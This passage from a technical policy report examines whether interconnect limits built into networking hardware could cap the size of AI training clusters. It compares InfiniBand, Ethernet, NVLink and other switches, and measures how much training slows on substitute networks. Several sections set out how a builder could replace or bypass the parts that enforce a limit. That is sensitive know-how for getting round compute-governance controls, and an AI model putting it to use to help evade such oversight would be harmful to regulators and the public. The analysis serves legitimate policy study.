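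The Ultra Ethernet specification could make substitution easier. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, released version 1.0 in June 2025. The specification defines a way to carry AI and supercomputing traffic over Ethernet and should let customers combine network cards, switches, optical parts and cables from different vendors. TechRepublic warns that open Ethernet does not make all these products interchangeable. A builder would still have to test its chosen cards and switches together at the planned cluster size.

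In the short run, availability may be a greater problem than compatibility. Dell'Oro expected in mid-2026 that limited supply would hold back the market for at least one to two years. A builder who suddenly needed a few hundred of the fastest switches would have to compete with the largest cloud companies, and this could delay a substitute network considerably. However, older or slower switches might be enough for data parallelism between pods, which needed only about 16 Gb/s per chip in the Llama example.

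### Network cards and DPUs

A network card controls the connections of its own server and can enforce partitions, limit the data rate or encrypt traffic. NVIDIA's InfiniBand cards also have a setting that prevents a server from changing the card's configuration, even when the customer has full control of the server. Locking a card's settings is therefore technically possible today, but the cloud company controls whether they are locked.

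A network card has even less information about the size of the cluster than a switch does. It can count the other cards it exchanges data with, but this number may stay the same as the cluster grows. In a ring, for example, each chip has two neighbours whether the ring has eight chips or 1,000. An adjustable cap that counts only a chip's direct partners has the same problem. To limit the whole cluster, the cards would need to identify themselves to one another and share information about the entire group.

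The chip can compute without a network card, and companies other than NVIDIA, such as Broadcom and AMD, sell Ethernet cards with RDMA for AI clusters. SAKURAONE and Cisco's design both replace NVIDIA's switches but keep its cards, so neither is evidence that the cards are as easy to replace. To work well, a different card must read and write the chip's memory directly, which requires support from the chip's driver software. Otherwise data has to pass through the server's main memory, which is slower.

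How easily a network card can be replaced also depends on the server's design. Many eight-chip servers have separate cards that a technician can exchange. Each compute tray in the GB300 rack instead has four integrated ConnectX-8 cards, one for each of its four chips. Replacing them would probably mean modifying the tray or finding another way to connect it. A limit placed in the cards is therefore harder to avoid in the newer racks than in older servers, and a builder who buys complete racks has fewer choices than one who buys parts.

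DPUs are easier to do without. In Cisco's version of the GB300 design, as in NVIDIA's own, they do not carry the traffic between chips. They can control and measure the data that passes through them, but they receive no information about the compute network. If a DPU's only purpose is to enforce a limit, a builder can replace it with an ordinary network card. A builder who needs its other functions can use a DPU made by AMD or Intel.

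But a limit that covered only the ConnectX-8 cards would leave a serious gap, because the DPUs connect to a fast network of their own. Each rack in Cisco's design has 36 DPU ports of 400 Gb/s, or 1.8 terabytes per second in total. This is a quarter of the capacity of the compute network, and about 13 times the 134 gigabytes per second that ordinary training would need for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. Congestion further into this network would reduce the usable rate, but the example shows why an interconnect limit has to cover every connection that leaves a pod.

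### NVLink switches

NVLink switches depend on a program called Fabric Manager, which sets up the NVLink connections between the chips and watches them for errors. NVIDIA (2019) describes it in a guide most recently updated to cover servers with B200 and B300 chips. In the newest eight-chip servers, a second program, which NVIDIA adapted from its InfiniBand subnet manager, sets the routes through the switches.

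Together, these programs have complete information about the chips in one NVLink group, but none about the rest of the cluster. Fabric Manager can also divide a group into partitions, so that chips can exchange data over NVLink only with others in the same partition. Cloud companies use this to rent parts of a server to different customers, and they control the switches from a separate virtual machine that the customers cannot access. A regulator could use partitions to make pods smaller than a server or rack, but this would not stop the owner from connecting many small pods over Ethernet.

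Chips that use NVLink switches also depend more on their network than chips that use Ethernet. If Fabric Manager is not running on a server with eight H100s, jobs that use several chips fail to start, according to DigitalOcean's *How do I fix a "system not initialized" error on multi-GPU Droplets?*. However, a chip can run some jobs without working NVLink connections. NVIDIA's guide describes a mode that splits a chip into several smaller virtual chips, and the chip cannot exchange data over NVLink in this mode.

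The startup failure shows that NVIDIA can prevent its chips from running jobs until approved software has configured the network. But Fabric Manager runs on the owner's server, and an administrator can edit its settings in a text file. NVIDIA did not design it to withstand tampering by the owner, so a regulator could not rely on it without much stronger protection.

No other company sells a switch that could directly replace NVIDIA's. NVLink is proprietary, and the switches are built into the systems they connect. An eight-chip H100 server has four switches on the same circuit board as the chips, and a B200 server has two. NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* describes the larger NVL72 rack, where nine switch trays connect to 18 compute trays through a fixed assembly at the back. A replacement switch would have to fit these connections, use the same signals and work with NVIDIA's driver and management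 software.

NVIDIA's physical designs already limit the size of NVLink groups. Builders could join two eight-chip A100 boards into a group of 16. H100 and B200 boards cannot be joined this way, so their groups are limited to eight chips. Anyone who wants a larger group has to buy a system NVIDIA designed for it, such as the 72-chip rack. This resembles a fixed set, although NVIDIA did not design it as a security measure and the chips have other ways to send data.

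A builder who wanted to avoid a limit in NVLink switches would therefore have to use a slower route, such as the server's internal PCIe connections or the scale-out network.

### Scale-up networks for other chips

Makers of other AI chips are moving towards scale-up networks with several suppliers. AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Intel and others founded the UALink initiative in 2024 as an open alternative to NVLink. Version 1.0 of its specification, released in April 2025, supports groups of up to 1,024 chips and 200 Gb/s per lane (a single data path). The specification would allow several companies to make compatible switches.

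The market has since turned to Ethernet. Marvell announced in late 2026 that it would stop developing dedicated UALink switches because its main customers had chosen Ethernet (Tom's Hardware, *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*, 2026). Marvell will still support UALink over Ethernet, in which chips use the UALink protocol but send their data through Ethernet-based equipment. AMD's MI455X platform already works this way.

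Another project, Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN), began in October 2025 within the Open Compute Project, an industry group for shared hardware designs. It aims to standardise fast and reliable data transfer while letting each chip maker choose how its chips read and write each other's memory. NVIDIA supports ESUN too, but this does not make its existing NVLink chips compatible with Ethernet scale-up switches.

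Scale-up Ethernet had entered volume production by the third quarter of 2026, according to the headline of Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026). DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same market, reports that shipments of 1.6-terabit switch ports passed one million. In January 2026, Dell'Oro still expected NVLink to remain prevalent in near-term scale-up networks but saw Ethernet as the long-term winner, according to Converge Digest.

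This trend weakens a limit enforced in scale-up switches. If an AMD chip can use Ethernet-based equipment inside its group, a builder may be able to replace a switch that enforces the limit with one from another company. The replacement would still need to support the chip's protocol with very short delays, which an ordinary office switch could not do. But the builder would not depend on a single manufacturer the way NVIDIA's customers do.

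An interconnect limit has less effect if a single scale-up group is large enough to be powerful on its own. A group of 1,024 chips as fast as NVIDIA's Rubin could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in just under two years at an MFU of 40 per cent. A regulator would therefore have to limit the size of scale-up groups as well as the connections between them.

Huawei connects its Ascend AI chips with its own technology, UnifiedBus. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 of these chips in one scale-up network. Huawei supplies the chips, the servers and the network, so a limit in NVLink or UALink switches would not affect this system. Huawei could build in its own limit, but a foreign regulator would need China's cooperation to require one. UnifiedBus cannot replace NVLink on NVIDIA's chips, which lack the necessary connections.

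### Networks without switches

A builder can also connect chips or servers directly with cables, as small systems already do. *Problem starting fabricmanager in Ubuntu 20.04 LTS*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes a machine with four A100 cards joined by NVLink bridges, which are short connectors between neighbouring cards. The reply explains that Fabric Manager does not apply to this machine because it has no NVLink switches.

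Connecting every chip directly to every other limits both the size of the group and the speed between chips. An H100 has 18 NVLink connections, so a fully connected group could not exceed 19 chips. In a group of eight, each chip could use two connections for each of its seven neighbours. Any pair could then exchange 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 450 through the switches. This would also require a new circuit board, because the NVLink connections on existing H100 boards all lead to the switches.

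Direct wiring works better for pipeline parallelism and for combining gradients in a ring, because each chip sends data only to its neighbours. Each ConnectX-8 card in Cisco's design has two 400 Gb/s ports, so every chip can have one link in each direction around a ring. One port has far more capacity than the ring between pods needed in the Llama example, so a builder could, in principle, carry the data-parallel traffic between pods without scale-out switches.

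Expert parallelism is much less suited to a ring, because any chip may need to send data to any other. In a ring of 128 machines, data for a randomly chosen machine crosses about 32 links. Most of each link's capacity is therefore taken up by data passing through to other machines, and the ring's total data rate is about one thirty-second of what a switched network with the same ports could deliver. Grids with more links per machine shorten the distances but need more ports and cables.

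Large rings also need many rounds to combine gradients, and one broken cable can stop the whole ring unless there is another route. A network with switches can send data around the fault or include a spare server. In a switchless network, a technician may have to move cables whenever the owner changes the size of a job. These drawbacks make direct wiring unattractive for a commercial cluster but tolerable for someone who wants to run a single large job and cannot buy suitable switches.

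Direct wiring still requires network cards. If the cards or the chips enforce a limit, removing the switches does not help.

### Comparing the parts

The table counts suppliers other than NVIDIA. Difficulty means how hard it is to get a replacement that works with a cluster of NVIDIA chips, except in the row on other chips. It does not include the loss of training speed.

| Part | Replacement | Independent suppliers | Difficulty |
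|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand switch | An Ethernet switch, with cards that support Ethernet | Probably none for current InfiniBand; several for Ethernet | Low to moderate |
| Subnet manager | OpenSM or another compatible program | At least one free alternative | Low, unless the switches require an approved program |
| Ethernet switch | Another vendor's switch, with SONiC or the vendor's own software | At least three makers of switch chips (Broadcom, Cisco and Marvell) and more switch brands | Low, but supply is tight |
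| Network card | Another Ethernet card with RDMA | At least two (Broadcom and AMD) | Moderate; high if the card is built into the tray |
| DPU | An ordinary network card or another DPU | At least two (AMD and Intel) | Low |
| NVLink switch | No direct replacement; data must take a slower route | None | Very high |
| Scale-up switch for other chips | An Ethernet-based switch that supports the chip's protocol | Several in development or production | Moderate, depending on the chip |
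| All scale-out switches | Direct cables between servers | No switch supplier needed | Moderate for rings and pipelines; high for expert parallelism |

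## How much speed does training lose on self-managed Ethernet?

Ethernet can nearly match InfiniBand in large training runs, but only with RDMA and careful tuning. In published comparisons at equal cluster sizes, training on well-tuned Ethernet took between 0 and 17 per cent longer. The loss is larger with default settings and much larger without RDMA, so an estimate has to distinguish three kinds of network:

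- well-tuned RoCE, where engineers have adjusted the switches, network cards and communication software to training traffic
- untuned RoCE, which uses the same equipment with its default settings
- plain TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, without RDMA

### Meta's paired clusters

The largest direct comparison comes from Meta, which built two clusters with 24,576 H100s each and 400 Gb/s per network connection (Meta, 2024). One uses RoCE, with Arista switches and open-design switches in the racks, and the other uses NVIDIA's Quantum-2 InfiniBand. Meta had little evidence that RoCE would work at this size, because its largest RoCE cluster until then had about 4,000 chips, while its InfiniBand research clusters had up to 16,000.

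Meta used both clusters to train Llama 3 models, and it chose the RoCE cluster for the largest. Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, including the 6.2-second steps, therefore describe an Ethernet network. Meta (2024) said in a later post that it had tuned both clusters to "equivalent performance". It did not publish training times for the same model on both, so their speeds could still differ by a few per cent.

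Tuning made a large difference. Meta tested AllGather, an operation in which every chip collects data from all the others. Small clusters reached more than 90 per cent of the ideal data rate without tuning, but one of the two large clusters (Meta does not specify which) ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. That cluster also exceeded 90 per cent after engineers changed how they placed jobs, routed traffic and configured the communication software.

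Some parts of Meta's RoCE network were slower than others. According to *Meta's H100 clusters*, a set of technical notes, the leaf switches had twice as much capacity towards the spine as the chips could use, to reduce congestion. The layer above the spine had only a seventh of full capacity. For chips with 400 Gb/s links, that is about 57 Gb/s per chip, still several times the average of about 8 Gb/s in the Llama example. Meta's communication software kept most traffic off this layer.

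### Why untuned Ethernet is slow

The most common problem is that large transfers collide on the same path. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens. Ethernet switches usually spread traffic using equal-cost multi-path routing (ECMP). The switch computes a number from the addresses and ports of each flow (a stream of packets between the same two endpoints) and uses it to choose one of several equally short paths. With thousands of small flows, the load evens out. Training chips instead send a few very large flows that all start at about the same time.

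If eight flows choose at random among eight links, the chance that each gets its own link is about 1 in 400. Usually at least two flows share a link, and each gets half the speed while another link is idle. The operation finishes only when the slowest flow does, so one collision can double the communication time for every chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware behind a large Chinese model, also attributes severe congestion on RoCE networks to default ECMP.

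Collisions then cause congestion. When data arrives at a switch port faster than it can leave, the switch stores the excess in a buffer, and an ordinary Ethernet switch discards packets once the buffer is full. RoCE handles these losses poorly because, as *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (2023) explains, it inherited a simple recovery method from InfiniBand, in which the sender resends the lost packet and everything it sent afterwards. If the network loses an acknowledgement instead, the sender may wait several milliseconds for a timer to expire.

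Operators therefore use priority flow control (PFC). A switch whose buffer is filling up signals the device sending to it to pause. This prevents most packet loss, but it also delays packets bound for uncongested ports. The paused device's own buffer may then fill up, making it pause the devices sending to it, so congestion at one port can spread through the network.

A single faulty part can slow training as much as congestion does. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam et al., 2024) describes a job on 768 chips in IBM's Vela cluster that suddenly became almost three times slower because one of its 96 servers had a power fault. In another job, a network port failed, which reduced the rate at which its server could send and receive data. The job kept running slowly until engineers removed the server. InfiniBand clusters have such faults too, but a builder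 without good monitoring may mistake the reduced speed for the network's normal speed.

### How engineers fixed it

Meta tried several ways to prevent collisions. It first assigned each flow a fixed path according to the destination rack. This worked if a whole rack ran the same job and no link was broken, but both conditions rarely held. In racks split between jobs, training performance fell by more than 30 per cent in the worst cases. Meta then doubled the capacity between leaf and spine switches, which solved the immediate problem but required twice as much network equipment.

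A cheaper remedy was to divide each large transfer into more flows. Meta's communication software spread its messages over several RDMA connections, and the switches included the connection number in their path calculation. This made AllReduce up to 40 per cent faster than with default ECMP. Meta also built a central controller that recalculated the routes about every 30 seconds. In tests with 128 chips, this was 5 to 10 per cent faster than the improved ECMP, and it let Meta reduce the spare uplink capacity from 100 to 12.5 per cent. But the controller performed worse when several links failed together, and Meta considered it too complex for its largest clusters.

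Congestion control was harder to get right. RoCE usually uses DCQCN, in which switches mark packets when a buffer passes a set threshold, the receiver reports the marks, and the sender slows down. Meta found that a strict threshold made AllReduce on 32 chips about 5 per cent slower. In another test, the best settings gained only 3 per cent and caused two to three times as many pauses.

Meta turned DCQCN off for its 400 Gb/s networks. Instead, the sending chip waits for a short "clear to send" message from the receiver, which limits how much data is in the network at once. Gangidi and colleagues report more than a year of stable operation this way. This agrees with *Impact of RoCE Congestion Control Policies on Distributed Training of DNNs* (2022), which had found that the proposed control schemes made little difference to training speed. However, IBM and the Japanese operators of SAKURAONE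 kept DCQCN-style control and tuned it, so there is no single setup for a builder to copy.

Much of the remaining loss was in software. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, is designed for round trips of less than 10 microseconds, but on Meta's network they took 22. Meta's engineers sent larger messages. They also gave priority to "clear to send" messages, which cut the 90th-percentile wait for them from 43 to 4 microseconds. Together, these and similar changes more than doubled communication speed in many cases.

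The work continues after the cluster opens. Meta once traced a loss of speed to a new software version in its spine switches. Another time, H100s sent larger bursts than earlier chips and exposed a fault in how the switches used their buffers, so packets were lost and some jobs failed. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), a summary of a talk by two Meta engineers, lists congestion, PFC, buffer and firmware problems in a later cluster of more than 100,000 chips, but does not compare it with InfiniBand at that size.

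### SAKURAONE

The most detailed recent comparison comes from SAKURAONE, the Japanese cluster of 800 H100s with open switch software. Its operators are a better model than Meta for most builders because they used commercial switches and a much smaller team.

The network has two halves with eight leaf switches each, and eight spine switches connect them. Each of a server's eight chips has its own 400 Gb/s card, and each card plugs into a different leaf switch. Chips in the same position in different servers therefore share a leaf switch, so much of their traffic does not have to cross the spine. This layout, called rail-optimised, reduces collisions without special routing.

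Konishi and colleagues ran two tests from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. They compared their times with official results from Eos, NVIDIA's own H100 cluster, which uses InfiniBand.

| Test | Chips | SAKURAONE, RoCE (minutes) | Eos, InfiniBand (minutes) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 256 | 105.3 | 96.7 | 9% |
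| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 512 | 58.3 | 49.8 | 17% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 768 | 41.9 | 33.2 (estimated) | 26% |
| Llama 2 fine-tuning, 70 billion parameters | 8 | 28.4 | 27.9 | 2% |
| Llama 2 fine-tuning, 70 billion parameters | 64 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 5% |

The 26 per cent figure is too high to use as a measurement. Konishi and colleagues estimated the Eos time by assuming that 768 chips would work exactly 1.5 times as fast as 512, which real clusters rarely achieve. They also divided the model differently at 768 chips.

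The other figures don't isolate the effect of the network either. The clusters have different servers, software and tuning, and SAKURAONE was 2 per cent slower even on a single server, which doesn't use the network between servers. The organisation behind MLPerf has also not verified the SAKURAONE results.

A profile of the 512-chip run helps to estimate how much of the 17 per cent came from the network. In the first pipeline stage, the profiled chip spent 78 per cent of each step computing, 19.3 per cent communicating and 2.7 per cent idle. Since these shares add up to the whole step, the 19.3 per cent is presumably exposed communication, and a perfect network could have saved no more than that. Eos finished in about 15 per cent less time, so InfiniBand would have had to remove three-quarters of the exposed communication to account for the whole difference. This seems unlikely, because almost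 90 per cent of all communication time went to transfers between pipeline stages, and that time can include waiting for a neighbouring chip to finish computing.

The results suggest that the gap grows with cluster size. Doubling the number of chips from 256 to 512 made SAKURAONE 1.81 times as fast and Eos 1.94 times as fast. The larger SAKURAONE run used both halves of the network, and the share of exposed communication rose from 16.4 to 19.3 per cent. Konishi and colleagues also increased the batch size, which may explain part of SAKURAONE's smaller speedup. Meta's experience with 24,576 chips is evidence that the gap need not keep growing, but Meta had more engineers and built more spare capacity into its network.

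MFU in these runs was 36 to 41 per cent. Konishi and colleagues calculated it from the H100's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice its 16-bit rate, so these figures look low beside MFUs based on the 16-bit peak.

#### Three months of real training

From January to March 2025, one project used the whole cluster to adapt two models of about 70 billion parameters to Japanese medical text. Most jobs ran on a single server, but jobs on 17 or more servers took up 73 per cent of the chip time. Among jobs on 17 to 32 servers, about one in seven ran for more than a week, and the median job kept its chips busy 98.4 per cent of the time. The usual measure of utilisation also counts a chip as busy while it runs communication code, so this figure is weaker evidence of speed than it seems.

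The network was a noticeable but minor source of trouble. The operators recorded 21 faults, of which nine involved the AI chips and five involved the switches between servers. One of the switch faults slowed communication between rails. Failed jobs of every kind used only 0.3 per cent of the chip time, although users also cancelled some jobs after a fault.

In the busiest minute of a 64-server job, each network port carried about 22.6 gigabytes per second in both directions combined. If traffic was roughly equal each way, that is about 90 gigabits per second per direction, less than a quarter of the port's capacity. This rate was still far above the average for gradients between pods, probably because these ports also carried traffic that would stay inside a pod. In a 32-server job, six ports on one server reached 18.9 gigabytes per second, but the other two reached only 8.

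Konishi and colleagues did not record how often switches marked packets or sent pause signals, so we can't tell whether the ports carried so little traffic because the jobs needed no more or because congestion held them back. Low demand or congestion could also explain the two slow ports, though the links inside the server showed the same imbalance. One-minute averages hide the short bursts in which congestion is most likely. The cluster sustained long training runs, but we can't tell from its records how much faster a better network would have made them.

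### IBM, DeepSeek and Cisco

IBM's results on its Vela cluster are closer to Meta's. Vela uses RoCE and A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Gershon and colleagues measured 140 trillion operations per second per chip while training a 13-billion-parameter model on 256 chips. An earlier paper on NVIDIA's Megatron training software reported 135 to 142 trillion for models of similar size on InfiniBand. The models and software differed somewhat, so this is only rough evidence of equal speed.

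Other differences between clusters can easily affect training speed more than the network does. Bloomberg reported 101 trillion operations per second per chip for its own language model on 512 rented A100s, and IBM reached 160 trillion with the same model on Vela. IBM nevertheless chose InfiniBand for its next cluster, Blue Vela, because it found InfiniBand easier to deploy and manage in a dedicated data centre.

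*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* is less favourable to RoCE. It reports that a 64-byte message took 3.6 to 5.6 microseconds over RoCE in tests and 2.8 to 3.7 over InfiniBand. It concludes that these delays and limits on scaling still keep RoCE from fully meeting the needs of large AI systems.

The delay affects some traffic much more than other traffic. An extra 0.8 to 1.9 microseconds in each of the 2,046 rounds of a 1,024-chip ring adds only 2 to 4 milliseconds to a training step that may last several seconds. Expert parallelism loses more time because it exchanges many small messages in every expert layer. Training a mixture-of-experts model will therefore probably slow down more than the GPT-3 and Llama results suggest, unless most expert traffic stays on NVLink.

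Cisco (2025) claims that its Ethernet switches match or exceed InfiniBand in MLPerf tests. Its system with 64 H100s averaged 5.17 minutes on the Llama 2 fine-tuning test, excluding the fastest and slowest of ten runs. That is 13 per cent longer than the 4.57 minutes that Eos, NVIDIA's own InfiniBand system, took with the same number of chips in the next round of the benchmark. Cisco's claim therefore does not hold against Eos, though it may hold against slower InfiniBand systems.

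### Claims of large gains over standard Ethernet

Suppliers and researchers also report that new products make Ethernet much faster, but the reported gains are rarely over InfiniBand or an already tuned network.

Cisco reports a 37.5 per cent gain from a feature that sends each packet along the least busy path, compared with default ECMP with no spare capacity. In the test, every chip sent data to every other, so the result is a fair measure of how much speed is lost to untuned routing under heavy traffic. Cisco does not use the feature in its own clusters, because their jobs are small enough for most traffic to pass through a single leaf switch.

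*OptiNIC* (2025) describes a research network card that completed AllReduce and similar operations 1.6 to 2.5 times as fast as ordinary RoCE. Unlike RoCE, OptiNIC doesn't resend lost packets, so training has to tolerate the missing data. Losses averaged less than 1 per cent in the main tests. With losses of 4 to 5 per cent, OptiNIC's delays were as little as a fifth of RoCE's.

NVIDIA's Spectrum-X is a set of Ethernet switches and cards with adaptive routing, which moves traffic away from busy paths, and congestion control based on measurements from the cards. *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025) says InfiniBand provides the same functions, but reports no measured gain from them. If they work as described, a company can buy much of what Meta's engineers had to build.

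In August 2026, Meta (2026) presented MetaRoCE, a redesigned form of RDMA for Ethernet. The network card spreads packets over many paths, accepts them in any order and resends only the missing ones. The switches need only two common features, packet marking and ECMP, and do not need PFC. Meta tested MetaRoCE on 64 servers with AMD chips and reports that it was faster than RoCE, but doesn't say by how much. It also reports that MetaRoCE kept about 86 per cent of its speed when the network lost 1 per cent of packets.

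These are Meta's own results, and the baseline is again RoCE rather than InfiniBand. But the design could make substitute networks easier to build, because it moves the difficult work from the switches to the network card. Meta planned to publish the specification and a software version in October 2026. To get full speed, a builder would still need cards that support the design, and so far Meta has shown it working only on AMD's.

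### Plain TCP

Without RDMA, the loss is much greater. IBM compared TCP with RDMA on Vela by running an AllReduce over 1,024 chips. For messages of 500 megabytes or more, TCP reached about 6 gigabytes per second, while RDMA directly between the chips' memories reached 20 to 30. For 8-megabyte messages, TCP reached 0.2 gigabytes per second and RDMA reached 2.

TCP is slower because the server copies data from the chip to main memory and then from there to the network card. The data crosses the same internal link twice, and that link becomes the bottleneck, so faster switches would not help. Avesani and colleagues note that this path through software becomes a greater obstacle as networks reach hundreds of gigabits per second.

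*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls TCP unsuitable for training on more than 16 chips. This is a rule of thumb about efficiency, not a technical limit. IBM opened its Vela cluster in 2022 without RDMA, which it added in 2023, and it has run a test using TCP on 1,024 chips.

In the Llama example, a server with eight chips has to send about 100 gigabytes per step if gradients are passed around a ring. IBM's rates must refer to a whole server, because eight chips at 30 gigabytes per second each would exceed the capacity of the server's network cards. At 6 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes about 17 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for the entire original step. A step would therefore take between 17 and 23 seconds, roughly three to four times as long as before, depending on how much of the transfer overlaps with computation.

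Newer servers have faster internal links than Vela's and might do better. Traffic inside each pod would also slow down if it used TCP, and the estimate leaves out that slowdown. But even this poor network is far faster than an interconnect limit would allow. The 16 servers of a Llama pod could together send 96 gigabytes per second, more than 750,000 times the 1 Mb/s limit that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

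### The loss and the skill required

Few operators publish training times for badly tuned networks, so the range for untuned RoCE rests partly on calculation. On Meta's early network, a 30 per cent fall in performance would have made a run about 43 per cent longer. In the SAKURAONE profile, communication took about 59 per cent of the step at 512 chips, but two-thirds of that time overlapped with computation. If all communication took twice as long, the step would become 19 to 59 per cent longer, depending on how much of the extra time also overlapped with computation. The upper figure is probably too high, since part of the communication time was spent waiting for other pipeline stages.

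| Network | Communication speed | Training time compared with InfiniBand | Skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned RoCE | Close to InfiniBand for large transfers | 0 to 17% longer | Specialists in switches, network cards and communication software, who also maintain the network |
| Untuned RoCE | Often half the tuned rate; as low as a tenth in bad cases | About 20 to 60% longer, and more in bad cases | Network engineers who can set up RDMA and PFC |
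| Plain TCP | A third to a fifth for large transfers; a tenth for small ones | About two to four times as long | Ordinary data-centre administration |

These ranges apply to models that send mostly gradients and pipeline traffic between servers, and they assume that NVLink still works inside each server. The measured training times for well-tuned RoCE come from clusters of at most 512 chips. Meta claims equal performance at about 24,000 chips but has not published training times.

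Few people knew how to tune these networks well when Meta and IBM began. Meta had run RoCE clusters for four years before it built the large one, and IBM says its upgrade came from several years of research that changed nearly every part of its cloud system. Since then, operators have published much of what they learned. Konishi and colleagues list the buffer thresholds they used, and Cisco's management software sets up PFC on all switches with a single checkbox.

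Even so, SAKURAONE's operators relied on their supplier's tests to choose those thresholds, and they say that coordinating firmware, drivers and RDMA software is demanding. Three of their 21 faults required replacement parts from a vendor, which took days to weeks to arrive. A builder who had to hide the cluster's purpose could not count on the same support, and might have to accept speeds closer to untuned RoCE's.

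## How much speed does training lose without NVLink switches?

Training a large model without NVLink switches would probably take anywhere from slightly longer to about twice as long as training it on ordinary eight-chip NVLink servers. The slowdown depends on the model and on how far the developer adapts it to slower links. Most of the evidence comes from calculations, simulations and clusters that also differ in other ways, so this range is less certain than the one for Ethernet.

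A builder who replaces only the scale-out switches keeps NVLink and avoids this loss. The loss matters if a regulator puts limits in the NVLink switches, or if a builder can only get chips that come as ordinary expansion cards. These cards exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection between the parts of a server.

### What tensor parallelism sends

*FLUX* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2024) describes what chips exchange in tensor parallelism when part of a layer multiplies the activations by two large matrices in turn. Each chip holds a slice of each matrix. Before the first multiplication, the chips share their activations so that each has the full set. After the second, each chip has only partial sums, so the chips add these together and divide the result among themselves.

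Together, the two exchanges move as much data as one AllReduce. The attention part of the layer, which relates tokens to one another, moves the same amount, and the backward pass repeats both transfers. This gives the four AllReduces per layer mentioned earlier.

Chang and colleagues test a layer with 12,288 numbers per token and matrices of 12,288 by 49,152. If eight chips process 8,192 tokens through a layer of this size at two bytes per number, the activations take up 201 megabytes. Each chip then sends 352 megabytes per AllReduce and 1.41 gigabytes per layer for one forward and backward pass.

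The layer has about 1.8 billion parameters, including attention matrices of the usual size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per chip. An, Bi and colleagues (2024) measured 220 trillion operations per second on an A100 expansion card and a PCIe rate of about 27 gigabytes per second in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*. The table uses these figures for the A100 and assumes that the H100 computes three times as fast and has twice the PCIe rate.

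| Chip | Computing time per layer | Transfer over NVLink | Transfer over PCIe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 51 ms | 5 ms | 52 ms |
| H100 | 17 ms | 3 ms | 26 ms |

On the A100, the PCIe transfer takes slightly longer than the computation. The layer would take 3 per cent longer than with NVLink if software could overlap all transfers with computation, and 86 per cent longer if it could overlap none. On the H100, the slowdown is larger, at 55 to 115 per cent, because computing speed has grown faster than PCIe speed.

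The data rate at which transfer and computing times are equal is:

**B = 2 × (N − 1) × P / (9 × h)**

Here *B* is the data rate in bytes per second, *N* the number of chips that share the layer, *P* the computing rate of one chip and *h* the number of values per token. Eight A100s need about 28 gigabytes per second, and eight H100s need 84. A larger batch doesn't lower the required rate, because the number of tokens does not appear in the formula. Using fewer chips does lower it, and two A100s need only 4 gigabytes per second, which PCIe can easily provide.

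PCIe is often slower than the table assumes. Avesani and colleagues note that traffic between chips may share its path with storage, network cards and the main processor, and that protocol data adds 5 to 10 per cent. In the servers An and colleagues tested, two of the eight chips shared a port that could carry only about 37 gigabytes per second in total. If each of those two chips got half of that, the A100 transfer would take 76 milliseconds, and the other six chips would have to wait.

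In each direction, an H100's NVLink is about seven times as fast as PCIe 5.0 and 14 times as fast as the older PCIe rate used in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The guide calls tensor parallelism over PCIe extremely slow and says NVLink is 28 times as fast, which is too high because it compares NVLink's total for both directions with PCIe's speed in one.

Better software can recover part of the lost speed. Chang and colleagues divide each multiplication into small tiles and send each tile's data while the chip computes others. This overlapped up to 96 per cent of the communication with computation and made training up to 1.24 times as fast on clusters of 128 chips. The method does not require NVLink, since they tested it on A100s with PCIe as well as on A100s with NVLink and H800s.

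### Replacing tensor parallelism with a longer pipeline

A developer without fast links can also replace tensor parallelism with pipeline parallelism, which sends much less data. But a longer pipeline leaves chips idle while it fills at the start of each batch and empties at the end.

With a common schedule, each chip is idle for *p* − 1 turns per step, where *p* is the number of pipeline stages and a turn is the time a stage takes to process one piece forwards and backwards. Suppose 64 chips hold one copy of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and each copy processes 128 pieces per step. With eight-way tensor parallelism, the pipeline has eight stages and the idle time adds 5 per cent to the computing time. Without tensor parallelism, the pipeline has 64 stages and the idle time adds 49 per cent, so each step takes about 41 per cent longer than with it.

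Using 512 pieces would reduce this loss to 11 per cent, but the batch size would then limit training to fewer chips. If each piece contains 2,048 tokens, 512 pieces make about a million tokens per copy. A batch of ten million tokens is then enough for only about nine copies, or fewer than 600 chips. With 128 pieces, it is enough for about 2,400 chips. Giving up tensor parallelism therefore tends to slow larger clusters more, though better schedules reduce the idle time.

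### Fire-Flyer

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its early language models on Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster with no NVLink switches. The cluster contained 10,000 A100 expansion cards (An et al.). DeepSeek chose the hardware in 2021, before large language models became its main work. Each server had eight A100s and one 200 Gb/s InfiniBand card, while NVIDIA's own A100 server had nine InfiniBand cards.

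The cluster is best known for reaching about 80 per cent of the performance of NVIDIA's servers at 60 per cent of the cost. The performance figure is based on a test of matrix multiplication on the chips, where the result was 83 per cent. That test reflects the lower speed of the expansion cards and does not measure the speed lost through slower links.

DeepSeek had to write its own software to combine gradients. The chips copy their gradients to the server's main memory, the main processor adds up the eight sets, and the servers then exchange only the totals. Each chip's data crosses PCIe once in each direction. The software reached 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for NVIDIA's NCCL library on the same machines.

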